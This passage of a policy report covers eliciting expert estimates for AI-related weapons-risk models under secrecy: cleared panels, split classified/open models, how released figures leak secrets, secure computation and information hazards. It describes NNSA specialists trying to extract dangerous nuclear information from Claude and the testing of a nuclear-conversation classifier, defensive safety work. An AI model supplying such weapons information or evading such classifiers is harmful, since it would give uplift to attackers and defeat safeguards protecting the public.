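| Fully cleared panel | Numbers that have passed security review, with most reasons left in classified storage | It is slow and small, and outsiders cannot question it |
| Cleared people answering an open survey | Many anonymous opinions | Nobody can tell which answers rest on restricted knowledge |
| Former officials | Numbers with reasons they can publish | Their knowledge ages |
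| Open panel with one cleared adviser | Numbers, public reasons and a list of estimates that look wrong | The objections can leak secrets, and nobody can challenge the adviser |

Every panel member must be cleared for the experts to debate the secret information itself and find out why one member's estimate is far from the rest. The US government's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment is a precedent for putting expert estimates into a classified model. But a panel drawn from one programme may share that programme's blind spots, so the sponsor should look for members from several agencies, even though this requires more permissions.

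An open survey reaches far more people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports the answers of 111 current and former officials, military officers and outside specialists to about 70 questions. The think tank worked with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 21% in the intelligence agencies and 13% in the Energy Department or its laboratories. Nearly a quarter had worked in government for at least twenty years. The think tank kept individual responses confidential and published only totals and a few unattributed quotations.

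On biological and chemical weapons, 52% said AI favours the attacker and 12% said defences would keep pace. A third thought AI already adds meaningfully to the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. In cybersecurity, 57% expected AI to favour attackers in the near term, although 88% also expected significant or transformational gains for defenders. 40% thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2050.

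These results are hard to use in a risk model. The share of respondents who expect attackers to gain, 57%, is not the probability that attackers will gain, and it doesn't measure how much they would gain at any particular step. The respondents are also not a random sample of national security staff. About 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Many respondents have probably held clearances, given where they worked, but they could not lawfully include secrets in their answers. Few are the specialists a modeller most wants. At most about fourteen had worked for the Energy Department, and not all of those would know about weapons.

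The respondents' disagreements are more useful than the percentages. Some found AI-designed pathogens alarming, while others insisted that production and dissemination are still the main obstacle. They also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes pose the main threat. Veterans of closed programmes have direct experience relevant to the first question, and intelligence analysts may have evidence on the second. A survey like this can therefore help a modeller choose questions for a cleared panel, though it cannot replace one.

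Former officials are easier to recruit and can explain their answers more fully. They need no sponsor if they keep to unclassified knowledge, although prepublication review may delay their answers. They are most useful for the baseline without AI, where their experience goes out of date slowly, but they are a poor source on how many groups are trying now. The government can brief them on newer intelligence only if they have current eligibility and a need to know, and doing so would turn the study into a cleared panel.

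A cleared adviser to an open panel can reveal secret information even by giving no reasons or numbers and saying only which estimates look wrong. An adviser who objects to three estimates out of twenty has in effect endorsed the other seventeen. If the panel can revise its estimates and ask again, it can also search for the secret value. When the adviser says whether the true figure is above or below an estimate, the panel can halve the range each time, so five answers narrow it from 100 percentage points to about three. If the adviser withholds the direction, the search is slower but still possible.

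The adviser could partly protect the secret by reversing each honest verdict with a probability of 0.2. If one estimate in ten is wrong, the panel would hear objections to 26% of its estimates (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), but only about 31% of those objections would be sincere. Most of the estimates sent back for rework would therefore be sound.

It is better for the adviser to submit a single list of objections after the last round, which the sponsor's security office approves as a whole before the panel sees it. On nuclear subjects, even this may conflict with the rule against commenting on the accuracy of published secrets. The adviser may also be mistaken, and the panel cannot check. An objection should therefore widen the published range or send the node to a cleared panel, but not replace the estimate.

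For most studies, it makes sense to use an open panel that includes former officials, plus a small cleared panel inside an agency for the few nodes where a secret could change a decision.

### People who know both weapons and AI

Experts with clearances do not necessarily know much about AI. A weapons scientist who last used a chatbot a year ago will probably underrate what current systems can do, and an AI researcher may not know which parts of a weapons programme are difficult. A report by the think tank CNAS (2025) finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, while the private sector lacks national security expertise. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) adds that companies lack classified intelligence about threats, and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. It calls for partnerships staffed by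 "cross-cleared personnel".

Splitting a node between the weapons scientist and the AI expert is only a partial solution. Neither can estimate how much an AI system helps with an obstacle that only the weapons scientist knows about, and the risk model often depends on that estimate.

One remedy is to clear AI specialists, but their employer can request clearances only for government work that needs them, many leading researchers are not US citizens, and the average wait for Top Secret is eight months. The secrecy duties that come with a clearance are also a burden for people whose careers depend on publishing. It is realistic to clear two or three specialists for one panel, but not a large share of the field.

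The other remedy is to bring the AI model into a classified facility, as Anthropic and US nuclear specialists did in the work that led to a classifier for nuclear questions. Weapons scientists can then try the model on the real obstacle, which gives better evidence than any guess about uplift. The company has to trust the facility with a valuable model, and the agency has to keep replacing it as newer ones appear. Scientists unused to AI may also get poor results from a capable model, so the panel still needs at least one cleared person who knows how to use it well. A sponsor that can arrange this remedy should try it first, because it provides direct evidence and needs fewer new clearances.

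### Institutions that already have clearances

Many federally funded research and development centres in the United States can skip most of the procedure because they already have a sponsor, cleared staff and secure rooms. Some people have proposed them as assessors of AI risk for the same reason. Universities, companies or non-profits run these centres for the government under long-term agreements. RAND runs several, and nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories have the same status. The nuclear weapons laboratories employ many of the people who could answer the questions at the technical nodes of a nuclear model. The drawback is that a centre depends on the agency that funds it, and that agency has a say in which questions it studies.

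The government also has a standing group for testing AI systems, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced in November 2024. Its founding members were the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Their tasks include developing new evaluations, attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, and conducting joint national security risk assessments.

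TRAINS survived the change of administration. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, leads it. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. It is the closest thing the United States has to a permanent pool of cleared weapons specialists with access to AI models. However, capability tests supply only one input to a risk model, and someone would still have to elicit the probabilities. Outsiders may also see less of the results. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Director told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models.

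### Allied experts

Much of the relevant experience is outside the United States. Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons scientists, and several allies have strong biodefence laboratories and cyber agencies. An American panel can use very few of these people, because non-citizens do not qualify for a US security clearance, as DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states.

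Non-US citizens can receive a Limited Access Authorization, which covers a single project up to Secret level and ends with that project. The contractor must show that the person has rare skills that the contract urgently needs, and that no suitable American is readily available. The applicant undergoes the more demanding investigation used for Top Secret clearance, and cannot have temporary access in the meantime. The authorisation does not cover nuclear Restricted Data, intelligence information or anything the United States has not approved for release to the person's own country. An allied scientist could perhaps advise on a Secret biodefence question, but not on the main technical nodes of a nuclear model.

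Governments can share more with each other than a contractor can share with an individual. Under rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, foreign nationals may attend a classified gathering if they have the right export licence, disclosure authority and security assurance on file. This helps officials sent by an allied government but does little for an independent academic. It would be simpler for each country to put the same written questions to its own cleared panel and exchange whatever its security reviewers release. The panels could not debate each other, but the governments could arrange a classified discussion wherever the panels' answers differed widely.

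Parallel panels work only if both have access to the same AI systems, and in September 2026 that access became uncertain. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said Washington wanted to be sure the systems were secure before allies received them. The British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company at first offered only to American organisations.

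The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. A joint study should still get written agreement on model access before it recruits anyone, because British experts cannot judge the uplift from a system they have not been allowed to test, even with every clearance their own government can grant.

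## Splitting a model into classified and open parts

If only a few nodes of a catastrophe model need cleared experts, its builders can divide it into a classified component, which a government estimates and stores, and an open component, which anyone can read and recalculate. A released value is a number or other product that passes from the classified component to the open one after security review, the official check that it discloses nothing classified. Choosing which values to release is the hard part, because a figure precise enough to use in a calculation would often reveal the classified information behind it.

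### Building the two components

The modeller starts with the full diagram and marks the nodes whose estimates depend on classified facts. These nodes and any closely linked to them go inside the classified boundary. The open diagram should show each restricted part as one coarse node with a neutral name, such as "production", even if the cleared panel splits it into ten, because the finer detail may reveal where an obstacle lies. A classification specialist should check the open diagram before anyone outside sees it.

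The open part of a model may also produce Restricted Data, even from public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes how an undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and how the government classified his work.

The classified and open parts of the model need the same definition of each node where they connect. For each one, the cleared panel should write an unclassified sentence stating the event, the kind of attacker, the assumed AI capability and the earlier steps that have already succeeded. Otherwise the open modellers may multiply probabilities that describe different attackers.

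The cleared panel can receive unclassified information freely, so it should have all the open estimates and the reasons for them. This helps with estimating uplift, which few weapons scientists can judge well. AI specialists outside the panel can estimate how much a system multiplies the odds of success at a general type of task, and the panel can apply that estimate to its secret baseline. If the specialists think AI doubles the odds, a baseline probability of 0.3 becomes 0.46 and one of 0.02 becomes 0.04. The specialists never learn which baseline is correct. Someone with a clearance still has to judge whether the doubling would hold for the real obstacle.

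The panel then submits its value for security review with the open component, because a reviewer who sees only the value cannot tell what readers could calculate from it. The sponsor should decide the form of the release before the panel produces any estimates. If officials publish exact figures for harmless nodes and vague ones for sensitive nodes, readers can tell which nodes are sensitive.

The last step is to combine the restricted node's value with the open estimates. If the agency releases that value, anyone can rerun the model with their own assumptions about the rest. The agency can instead run the whole model internally and release only the total, but outsiders then need a new release whenever an open estimate changes, which may be every few months when the estimates depend on AI systems. Releasing only the total often gives the restricted value no extra protection, even though it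 looks safer.

### What a published total gives away

Take the invented attack model used earlier to value information. Attackers make 0.5 attempts a year, acquisition succeeds with probability 0.2 and delivery with probability 0.5, and all three figures are public. The cleared panel puts production at 0.3. The agency keeps that number secret and publishes only the expected frequency of successful attacks, 0.015 a year. Any reader can divide:

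production = 0.015 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3

Readers can work out what the panel believes even if the public inputs are wrong, because they only need to know which inputs the agency used. Uncertainty about the true number of attempts therefore does not protect the secret.

Withholding the other inputs helps only until the agency publishes a new total. If the total falls from 0.015 one year to 0.0075 the next, and readers know that only the production estimate has changed, they can tell that this estimate has halved. Publishing a separate total for each level of AI capability in Murray and colleagues' method would reveal even more. A sharp rise between the third and fourth levels would show readers roughly what an AI system must be able to do to overcome the obstacle.

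Government decisions can also reveal the production probability. In the example, where each successful attack costs $10 billion, a safeguard that removes 80% of the expected loss saves $400 million a year multiplied by the production probability. If the government says it would buy the safeguard for $110 million a year but not for $130 million, readers who assume it followed the model can infer that the probability is between 0.275 and 0.325. The security reviewer should therefore check both the model's published figures and any announcement that relies on the model.

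### Choosing what to release

The table shows what different releases would reveal in this example if all the other inputs are public.

| Released value | In the example | What readers learn about production | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.015 successes a year | It is 0.3 | Hides how sure the panel is |
| Distribution | Centred on 0.015, probably between 0.01 and 0.02 | It is about 0.3, probably between 0.2 and 0.4 | Very little |
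| Broad band | Between 0.005 and 0.05 successes a year | It is at least 0.1 | Leaves some decisions open |
| Ranking | Production is likelier to succeed than acquisition and less likely than delivery | It is between 0.2 and 0.5 | Gives no total unless the other values are public |
| Threshold | Expected loss is above $50 million a year | It is above 0.1 | Answers one question only |

Releasing a distribution is most useful, because modellers can carry the panel's uncertainty through to the total. It can also disclose more than a point estimate. If the panel were unsure whether production was easy or hard, its distribution would have one peak near 0.3 and another near 0.02, and readers would see that the estimate probably depends on a single hidden fact. Publishing only the average, 0.104, would conceal the two peaks, but it would give modellers a number that is wrong whether production is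 easy or hard.

The band is enough to justify the $40 million safeguard from the earlier example, which pays for itself if production is at least 0.1. It is too wide to show whether the same protection is worth buying for $100 million. At the panel's figure of 0.3, the safeguard saves $120 million and is worth buying, but the band only places the saving between $40 million and $400 million. An agency can reduce this problem by setting the edges of its bands at the values where a decision would change.

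In the table, a ranking narrows production more than a band does because the steps ranked on either side of it have public values. When the other values are secret too, a ranking discloses much less and can still be helpful. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a report by a committee advising the US government, concludes that relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker than absolute ones, and easier to communicate. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same countermeasure first. But a government can't tell from a ranking alone whether any countermeasure is worth the money.

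How much a threshold verdict reveals depends on what readers already know, even though it looks like the safest kind of release. The open-literature experts in the earlier example thought production was either 0.3 or 0.02. If the agency tells them that expected loss is above $50 million, they can infer that production is 0.3. Reviewers have to consider what the best-informed readers already believe, as well as the explicit content of the release.

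AI companies already publish threshold verdicts instead of probabilities, although theirs concern what a system can do rather than the risk of an attack. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that neither Sonnet 5.5 nor the more capable Opus 5.5 has reached its higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. The two models receive the same verdict on that threshold even though Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5's abilities in that area are well below those of Opus 5.5, and gives the models different safeguards.

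Some releases contain even less. In its system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, spent two or three days within a one-week window testing whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and new ideas for biological threats, but Anthropic gives no findings. A modeller can use this as evidence that testing took place, but not to change any estimate.

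Threshold verdicts also need a suitable model. Jackson and colleagues recommend conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates for this purpose, and note that many current models work more like lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. If a lower-bound model puts the risk above a threshold, the verdict is fairly strong, provided the model's inputs are sound, but a verdict of "below" may only mean that the modellers left out important scenarios.

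Combining nodes is another way to hide a value. Suppose the probability of acquisition is also secret, and the agency releases only the probability that acquisition and production both succeed, 0.06. Readers can't tell whether the separate probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3 or 0.6 and 0.1. They can still calculate the total risk, but they know less about how much AI could increase it. AI could raise a production probability of 0.3 by a factor of at most 3.3, and one of 0.1 by a factor of up to ten. Readers also can't compare a measure that makes acquisition harder with one that makes production harder unless the agency does the comparison for them.

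### When the split loses a dependence

Splitting a model can make its answer wrong even when every released value is accurate. Suppose the cleared panel cannot settle whether production is easy or hard, and gives the easy case a probability of 0.3 and the hard case 0.7. Production succeeds with probability 0.3 in the easy case and 0.02 in the hard one. This time, whatever makes production easy also helps with delivery, which succeeds with probability 0.85 in the easy case and 0.35 in the hard one. The average probabilities of success are 0.104 for production and 0.5 for delivery, as before.

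If the agency releases the first average and an open panel supplies the second, the modeller will multiply them:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.104 × 0.5 = 0.0052 successes a year

The correct calculation keeps each case together and averages at the end:

0.5 × 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.35) = 0.00814 successes a year

The split model's answer is 36% too low because it uses 0.5 as the chance of delivery, when the chance given successful production is 0.78. Most attacks that succeed at production do so in the easy case, where delivery usually succeeds too. Each step in a chain of events needs a probability that assumes the earlier steps succeeded, and an open panel that does not know how production and delivery are linked cannot supply that probability for delivery.

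An error of this size can change a decision. At $10 billion per attack, the expected loss is $81 million a year, but the split model gives $52 million. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and removes 80% of the loss would save $65 million a year, but the government would reject it because the split model's estimate of the saving is under $42 million. The split model can also overstate the risk. If delivery were 0.15 in the easy case and 0.65 in the hard one, its average would still be 0.5, but the split model's estimate would be 2.3 times the true risk.

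The simplest fix is to keep linked nodes on the same side of the boundary. The cleared panel estimates both production and delivery, and the agency releases the probability that both succeed, 0.0814. The total is then correct, and readers cannot work out either value separately, but outsiders can no longer replace the delivery estimate with a better one.

An open panel can still contribute by estimating delivery in each of the two cases without being told how likely either one is. The cleared panel then weights those estimates in the classified part of the model. This works only if the modeller can describe the cases without revealing the hidden fact. When the dependence comes from AI itself, it is usually enough for both panels to assume the same level of AI capability at every node and calculate a separate total for each level. This adjustment can be made openly because the AI system's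 capability is not secret here.

### A study with public and classified phases

A National Academies committee split its study of the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism into open and classified parts, although it divided the questions and not the nodes of a model. Congress ordered the study in 2019 and the Defense Department commissioned it. In the first phase, the committee used only unclassified information to review scenarios, past research and methods. In the second, it held classified meetings over seven months to learn how US agencies assess these risks and use the results.

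According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the public version of the second report, the committee reconsidered its earlier conclusions against the classified evidence and changed none of them. This supports doing the open work first. It is weaker evidence that an open risk estimate would also hold up, because the committee did not estimate any risks, and classified evidence was unlikely to overturn conclusions such as the lack of direct evidence about nuclear war. The committee also had access only up to Secret level, and it did not receive several important documents at that level, including the classified Nuclear Posture Review.

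The full text of the second report contained Controlled Unclassified Information, which is not classified but which the government still restricts. The National Academies therefore published an abbreviated version in 2023 and an expanded one in 2024, in which the chapter on risk analysis grew from six pages to thirteen. A risk model could also contain such information after passing its classification review, so the sponsor's deadline should cover both that review and the check for controlled information.

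The committee found that agencies had divided the subject in a way that can miss dependencies between its parts. US intelligence agencies assess what adversaries want and can do. They do not usually assess American vulnerabilities and, for long-standing oversight reasons, do not analyse how adversaries interact with American plans. Senior officials often combine the pieces by judgement. But reducing a vulnerability can change what an adversary does, so the threat and the vulnerability are linked, as production and delivery are in the example. The committee found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism.

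One exception was a qualitative assessment by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, of the risk that deterrence will fail. Its analysts update the assessment daily, and the commander summarises it each week for the Secretary of Defense. The National Academies accepted that the assessment's sources and its focus on particular adversaries should stay classified, but thought the command could share the general scope and method more widely so that other experts could review them. Officials in other agencies either did not know about this assessment and a separate terrorism model at the Department of Homeland Security, or dismissed them, so both may have received too little scrutiny even inside the government.

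### Different detail for different readers

A model's owners can publish more than one number without publishing everything. One of the main recommendations in Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 paper is tiered disclosure, in which each audience gets the detail its clearance or legal mandate allows. They compare this to disclosing software vulnerabilities, where publication helps defenders prepare and makes people accountable, but too much detail helps attackers.

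Participants in their workshop thought that a model's structure would often be more useful to share than its parameter values, because the values are more sensitive and transfer less well to other settings. This is reasonable if the structure contains only widely known steps. But if it includes a route or obstacle missing from the open literature, the structure may be more sensitive than any of the values.

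In the attack example, the public could see the coarse diagram, the reasons behind the open estimates and whether the risk crosses the threshold. A regulator might also receive a band for each node and a list of the assumptions that, if they changed, would make the bands out of date. Only cleared reviewers would see the panel's numbers and classified reasons. A legal mandate does not replace a clearance, so a European regulator enforcing the EU's Code of Practice could not demand classified American estimates. It could see only what the US government had agreed to share.

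Security reviewers have to check each tier against everything its members can read elsewhere. If the agency publishes the total and gives a regulator the open inputs that it withheld from the public, the regulator can divide the total by those inputs and recover the secret.

The workshop participants also worried about liability. A company or agency that reveals a scenario before a defence exists may face legal action or damage to its reputation, so it has a reason to keep quiet. The participants suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith and an independent body to collect reports. The body would be modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. These are proposals from a workshop of 22 experts, not results from a working scheme.

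### A nuclear classifier built from classified expertise

Restricted knowledge can also move from the classified part to the open part in the form of a working tool. The best-documented case is a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic developed it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, and with the department's laboratories.

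In April 2024, NNSA specialists began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to receive it, and Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier.

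The partners then had to test the classifier, but the NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

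In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts, according to a correction to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, so if there were around 300 in all, about 80 were benign. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

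Even a low false-positive rate matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. Suppose one nuclear conversation in a thousand is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately making dangerous requests and did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic says the classifier works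 well in practice but has not given a detection rate for real traffic, which would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations it misses.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has called the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. Khlaaf argues that the classifier is moot if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good objection to any suggestion that the classifier guards classified information inside Claude, but a weaker answer to the worry that a capable model could combine public facts into something useful, as the Princeton student did in 1976.

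The classifier is a safeguard, and its detection rate does not measure how many people would try to build a weapon with AI or how likely they would be to succeed. The 5.2% miss rate should not go straight into a risk model either, because real attackers may disguise their questions in ways the test prompts did not cover. The procedure is the useful part for someone designing a split model. Cleared specialists used what they had learned in secret to write a shareable product, then checked how well it worked on artificial cases that both sides could see. An agency could test an open risk model similarly, by checking its results on invented scenarios.

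### Calculating with secrets that nobody can pool

Sometimes no single organisation is allowed to see all the secrets. Two allied governments may each hold estimates they won't show the other, or an AI company may hold confidential test results that bear on an agency's classified baseline. In such cases, the parties can calculate a joint result using secure multiparty computation, a family of cryptographic methods usually traced to a 1982 paper by Yao. *Achieving Secure and Differentially Private Computations in Multiparty Settings* (2017) describes each party as learning the final result and nothing else about the others' inputs.

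A simple version adds secret numbers, and it can multiply a chain of probabilities by adding their logarithms. If three agencies hold the probabilities for acquisition, production and delivery (0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), the first adds a large random number to the logarithm of its value and passes on the sum. The second and third add their own logarithms, and the first subtracts its random number from the total. This leaves the logarithm of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.03. At 0.5 attempts a year, that gives 0.015 successes a year. Real versions use wrap-around arithmetic, like the hours on a clock, so that the running total looks completely random to the agencies that handle it.

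*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011) addresses a similar problem by applying secure sums to financial exposures. More elaborate methods can fit statistical models. In *Achieving Both Valid and Secure Logistic Regression Analysis on Aggregated Data* (2011), Fienberg, Hall and Nardi designed a protocol that reveals only the final result, because intermediate values can expose the underlying data. They demonstrated it on US survey data divided between two parties.

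*Providing Accurate Models across Private Partitioned Data* (2017) acknowledges that releasing the final estimates can still disclose private data, even when the calculation is secure. If only two agencies multiply their values together in the chain, each can divide the result by its own value to recover the other's. With three agencies, each can still learn the product of the other two values.

The usual remedy is to add random noise to the result, under a standard called differential privacy. This works well for averages over thousands of people, where one person's data hardly affects the answer, but poorly when changing a single secret from 0.02 to 0.3 multiplies the answer by fifteen. The agencies could add a standard form of noise to the logarithm of the published figure, to guarantee that it never shifts a reader's odds between those two values by more than a factor of about 2.7. The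 figure would then be wrong by a factor of more than six about half the time.

The method also depends on honest and accurate inputs. *Real-time semiparametric regression for distributed data sets* (2013) notes that its summation protocol assumes that everyone follows the steps and enters their true data. In a risk model, an honest mistake is as damaging as a false entry, and the experts cannot catch it through debate because they never see each other's numbers or reasons. Multiplying separate averages also ignores any dependence between the quantities, unless the parties agree on a more complicated calculation that keeps the values for each case together. An agency would still need legal authority to enter a classified value and a security review before it could publish the result.

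Secure computation is therefore worth the effort only when the secrets belong to several owners who are legally barred from pooling them or unwilling to do so. If one agency is allowed to hold all the secrets, it can run the model on its own approved computer, and its experts can debate the inputs.

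## Asking experts whose knowledge is hazardous but not classified

Modellers can recruit a university biologist or an independent security researcher without a sponsor or a clearance. But unlike a nuclear weapons scientist, who can ask an official whether a fact is secret and who may hear it, these experts usually have nobody to ask, so they and the modellers have to decide for themselves what is safe to say.

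### Knowledge without an official gatekeeper

Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, so governments have controlled most of the work on them, and American law treats new information about them as secret from the start. Biology and computer security developed largely in universities and companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), an account of a roundtable with more than 50 experts, notes that much of the relevant innovation happens outside government and that responsibility for the risks is split among agencies, jurisdictions and private firms.

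In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells its maker privately and publishes once the maker has fixed it, or after a set period, often 90 days. This works because one company can repair the flaw. But a biologist who notices that a difficult step has become easy has no manufacturer to tell, and there may be nothing to repair.

If several people know the same dangerous fact, the least cautious of them decides whether it gets out. Suppose ten researchers know it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A study that asks ten experts to explain their answers creates the same problem, so it should ask each expert to consult someone else who knows the fact before sharing it.

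### How true information causes harm

The philosopher Bostrom (2011) introduced the idea of an information hazard in *Information Hazards*, which classifies hazards partly by how the information travels. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, because a capable developer can work out the details after hearing it or learning that somebody has shown it to be possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public, because attackers have many options to search through and singling out the most promising ones saves them effort.

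Attention hazards are a problem for risk modellers because their job is to find the steps that matter most. Bostrom warns that the more accurately defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. An expert therefore can't assume that their reasoning is safe to share just because every fact in it has appeared in a journal.

The danger of sharing an idea also depends on who hears it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable stressed that laboratory work relies on practical skill that people do not learn from text. A one-line idea may be enough for an experienced team but useless to a novice. AI systems that can fill in missing details would increase the number of people who could use such an idea, so experts may need to reconsider old judgements about what is safe to say.

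Two more of Bostrom's categories help explain why experts refuse invitations. Someone who knows too much may become a target. Serious academics may also avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks, and an important field then loses its best researchers. A modeller can ease the second worry by recruiting through a respected institution.

### The harm that secrecy does

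Bostrom set out to catalogue harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, so an expert cannot use the catalogue alone to decide whether to speak. But he does warn against clumsy suppression, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after the government tried to ban it.

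Secrecy can also keep information from people who would use it for protection. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that two journals leave the methods out of papers on the spread of bird flu between mammals. In March 2012, after the researchers revised the papers, the board supported publishing both, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Members had come to think that the findings could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, and that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse.

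The board was comparing how much the information would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. An expert on a modelling panel can make the same comparison, and can also ask whether a version of the information would give defenders most of the benefit. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable wanted evaluators to publish their findings for democratic accountability, but send the sensitive details to selected people through protected channels. This is sensible, but outside government nobody has clear authority to select those people.

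Too much caution also makes the estimates less accurate. An expert who keeps a mistaken belief private never hears the objection that would correct it, and each member of a cautious panel may be holding back a different mistake.

### Where this conflicts with good elicitation

A Delphi study improves estimates partly by getting panellists to share what they know. Suppose nine panellists think attackers would complete a step 10% of the time. The tenth says 60% because she has noticed that two published results together remove the main difficulty. If she explains this and the others agree, the panel's estimate rises to about 60%, and nine more people know the shortcut. If she keeps quiet, the average is 15%, a quarter of her estimate.

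She may be wrong. Another panelist might know that the two results don't work together, in which case 15% is too high, but the panel can find this out only by discussing what she is trying not to disclose.

Each additional listener raises the chance of a leak. If everyone who knows the shortcut has an independent 2% chance of accidentally revealing it, the chance of a leak rises from 2% when only she knows it to about 18% when all ten do. Unlike a cleared panel, this one probably has no approved room or computer, and its members face no prosecution for carelessness. Discussion also leaves behind emails, notes and automatic transcripts. At a public university, outsiders may be able to request some of these under public-records laws.

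### Protections and what they cost

A modeller can ask only about outcomes, such as how likely a given type of group is to complete a stage within a year, and not about how the group would do it. The question format that Murray and colleagues use is already close to this, and most of the hazard in their method lies in the written reasons. But from the estimates alone, the modeller can't tell whether the experts have the same route in mind. Suppose two experts each know of one route through a stage and give it a 0.2 chance of working. If it is the same route, the chance of getting through is 0.2. If they are thinking of two independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36.

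An outlying estimate can still reveal a shortcut, just as it can reveal classified information, so the modeller should publish only the panel's combined distribution. This makes it harder for outsiders to check how the panel reached its result.

Before the first round, the modeller can ask each expert privately whether a full explanation would include anything they would hesitate to publish, whether someone has already published it, and whether a defender could act on it. Experts who answer no to the first question can discuss the node normally. The answers also need protection, because a list of the nodes that worry people would show where the dangerous facts are. Asking about groups of nodes is safer than asking about each one.

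Screening relies on experts' sense of what is hazardous, and they will disagree. Cautious experts will withhold harmless reasons that would have improved the estimate. Screening with a language model is a poor solution. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that models' danger ratings for chemistry questions agreed only weakly with experts' ratings. Pasting an expert's reason into a commercial chatbot would also share it with another company.

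The modeller can use a small group, because three or four people who trust each other can debate the real reasons for their estimates. A smaller panel is less accurate, by an amount that depends on how different its members are. If panellists' errors are independent and of similar size, cutting a panel from twelve to four makes the typical error of its average about 73% larger. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the members trained in the same places and read the same papers, the increase is only about 7%. But a panel with correlated errors has a large shared error at either size, and people tend to trust colleagues who resemble them. The modeller should therefore choose members from different laboratories and specialities, even if they take longer to trust each other. Outsiders will reasonably suspect that a group of friends has gone easy on its own arguments.

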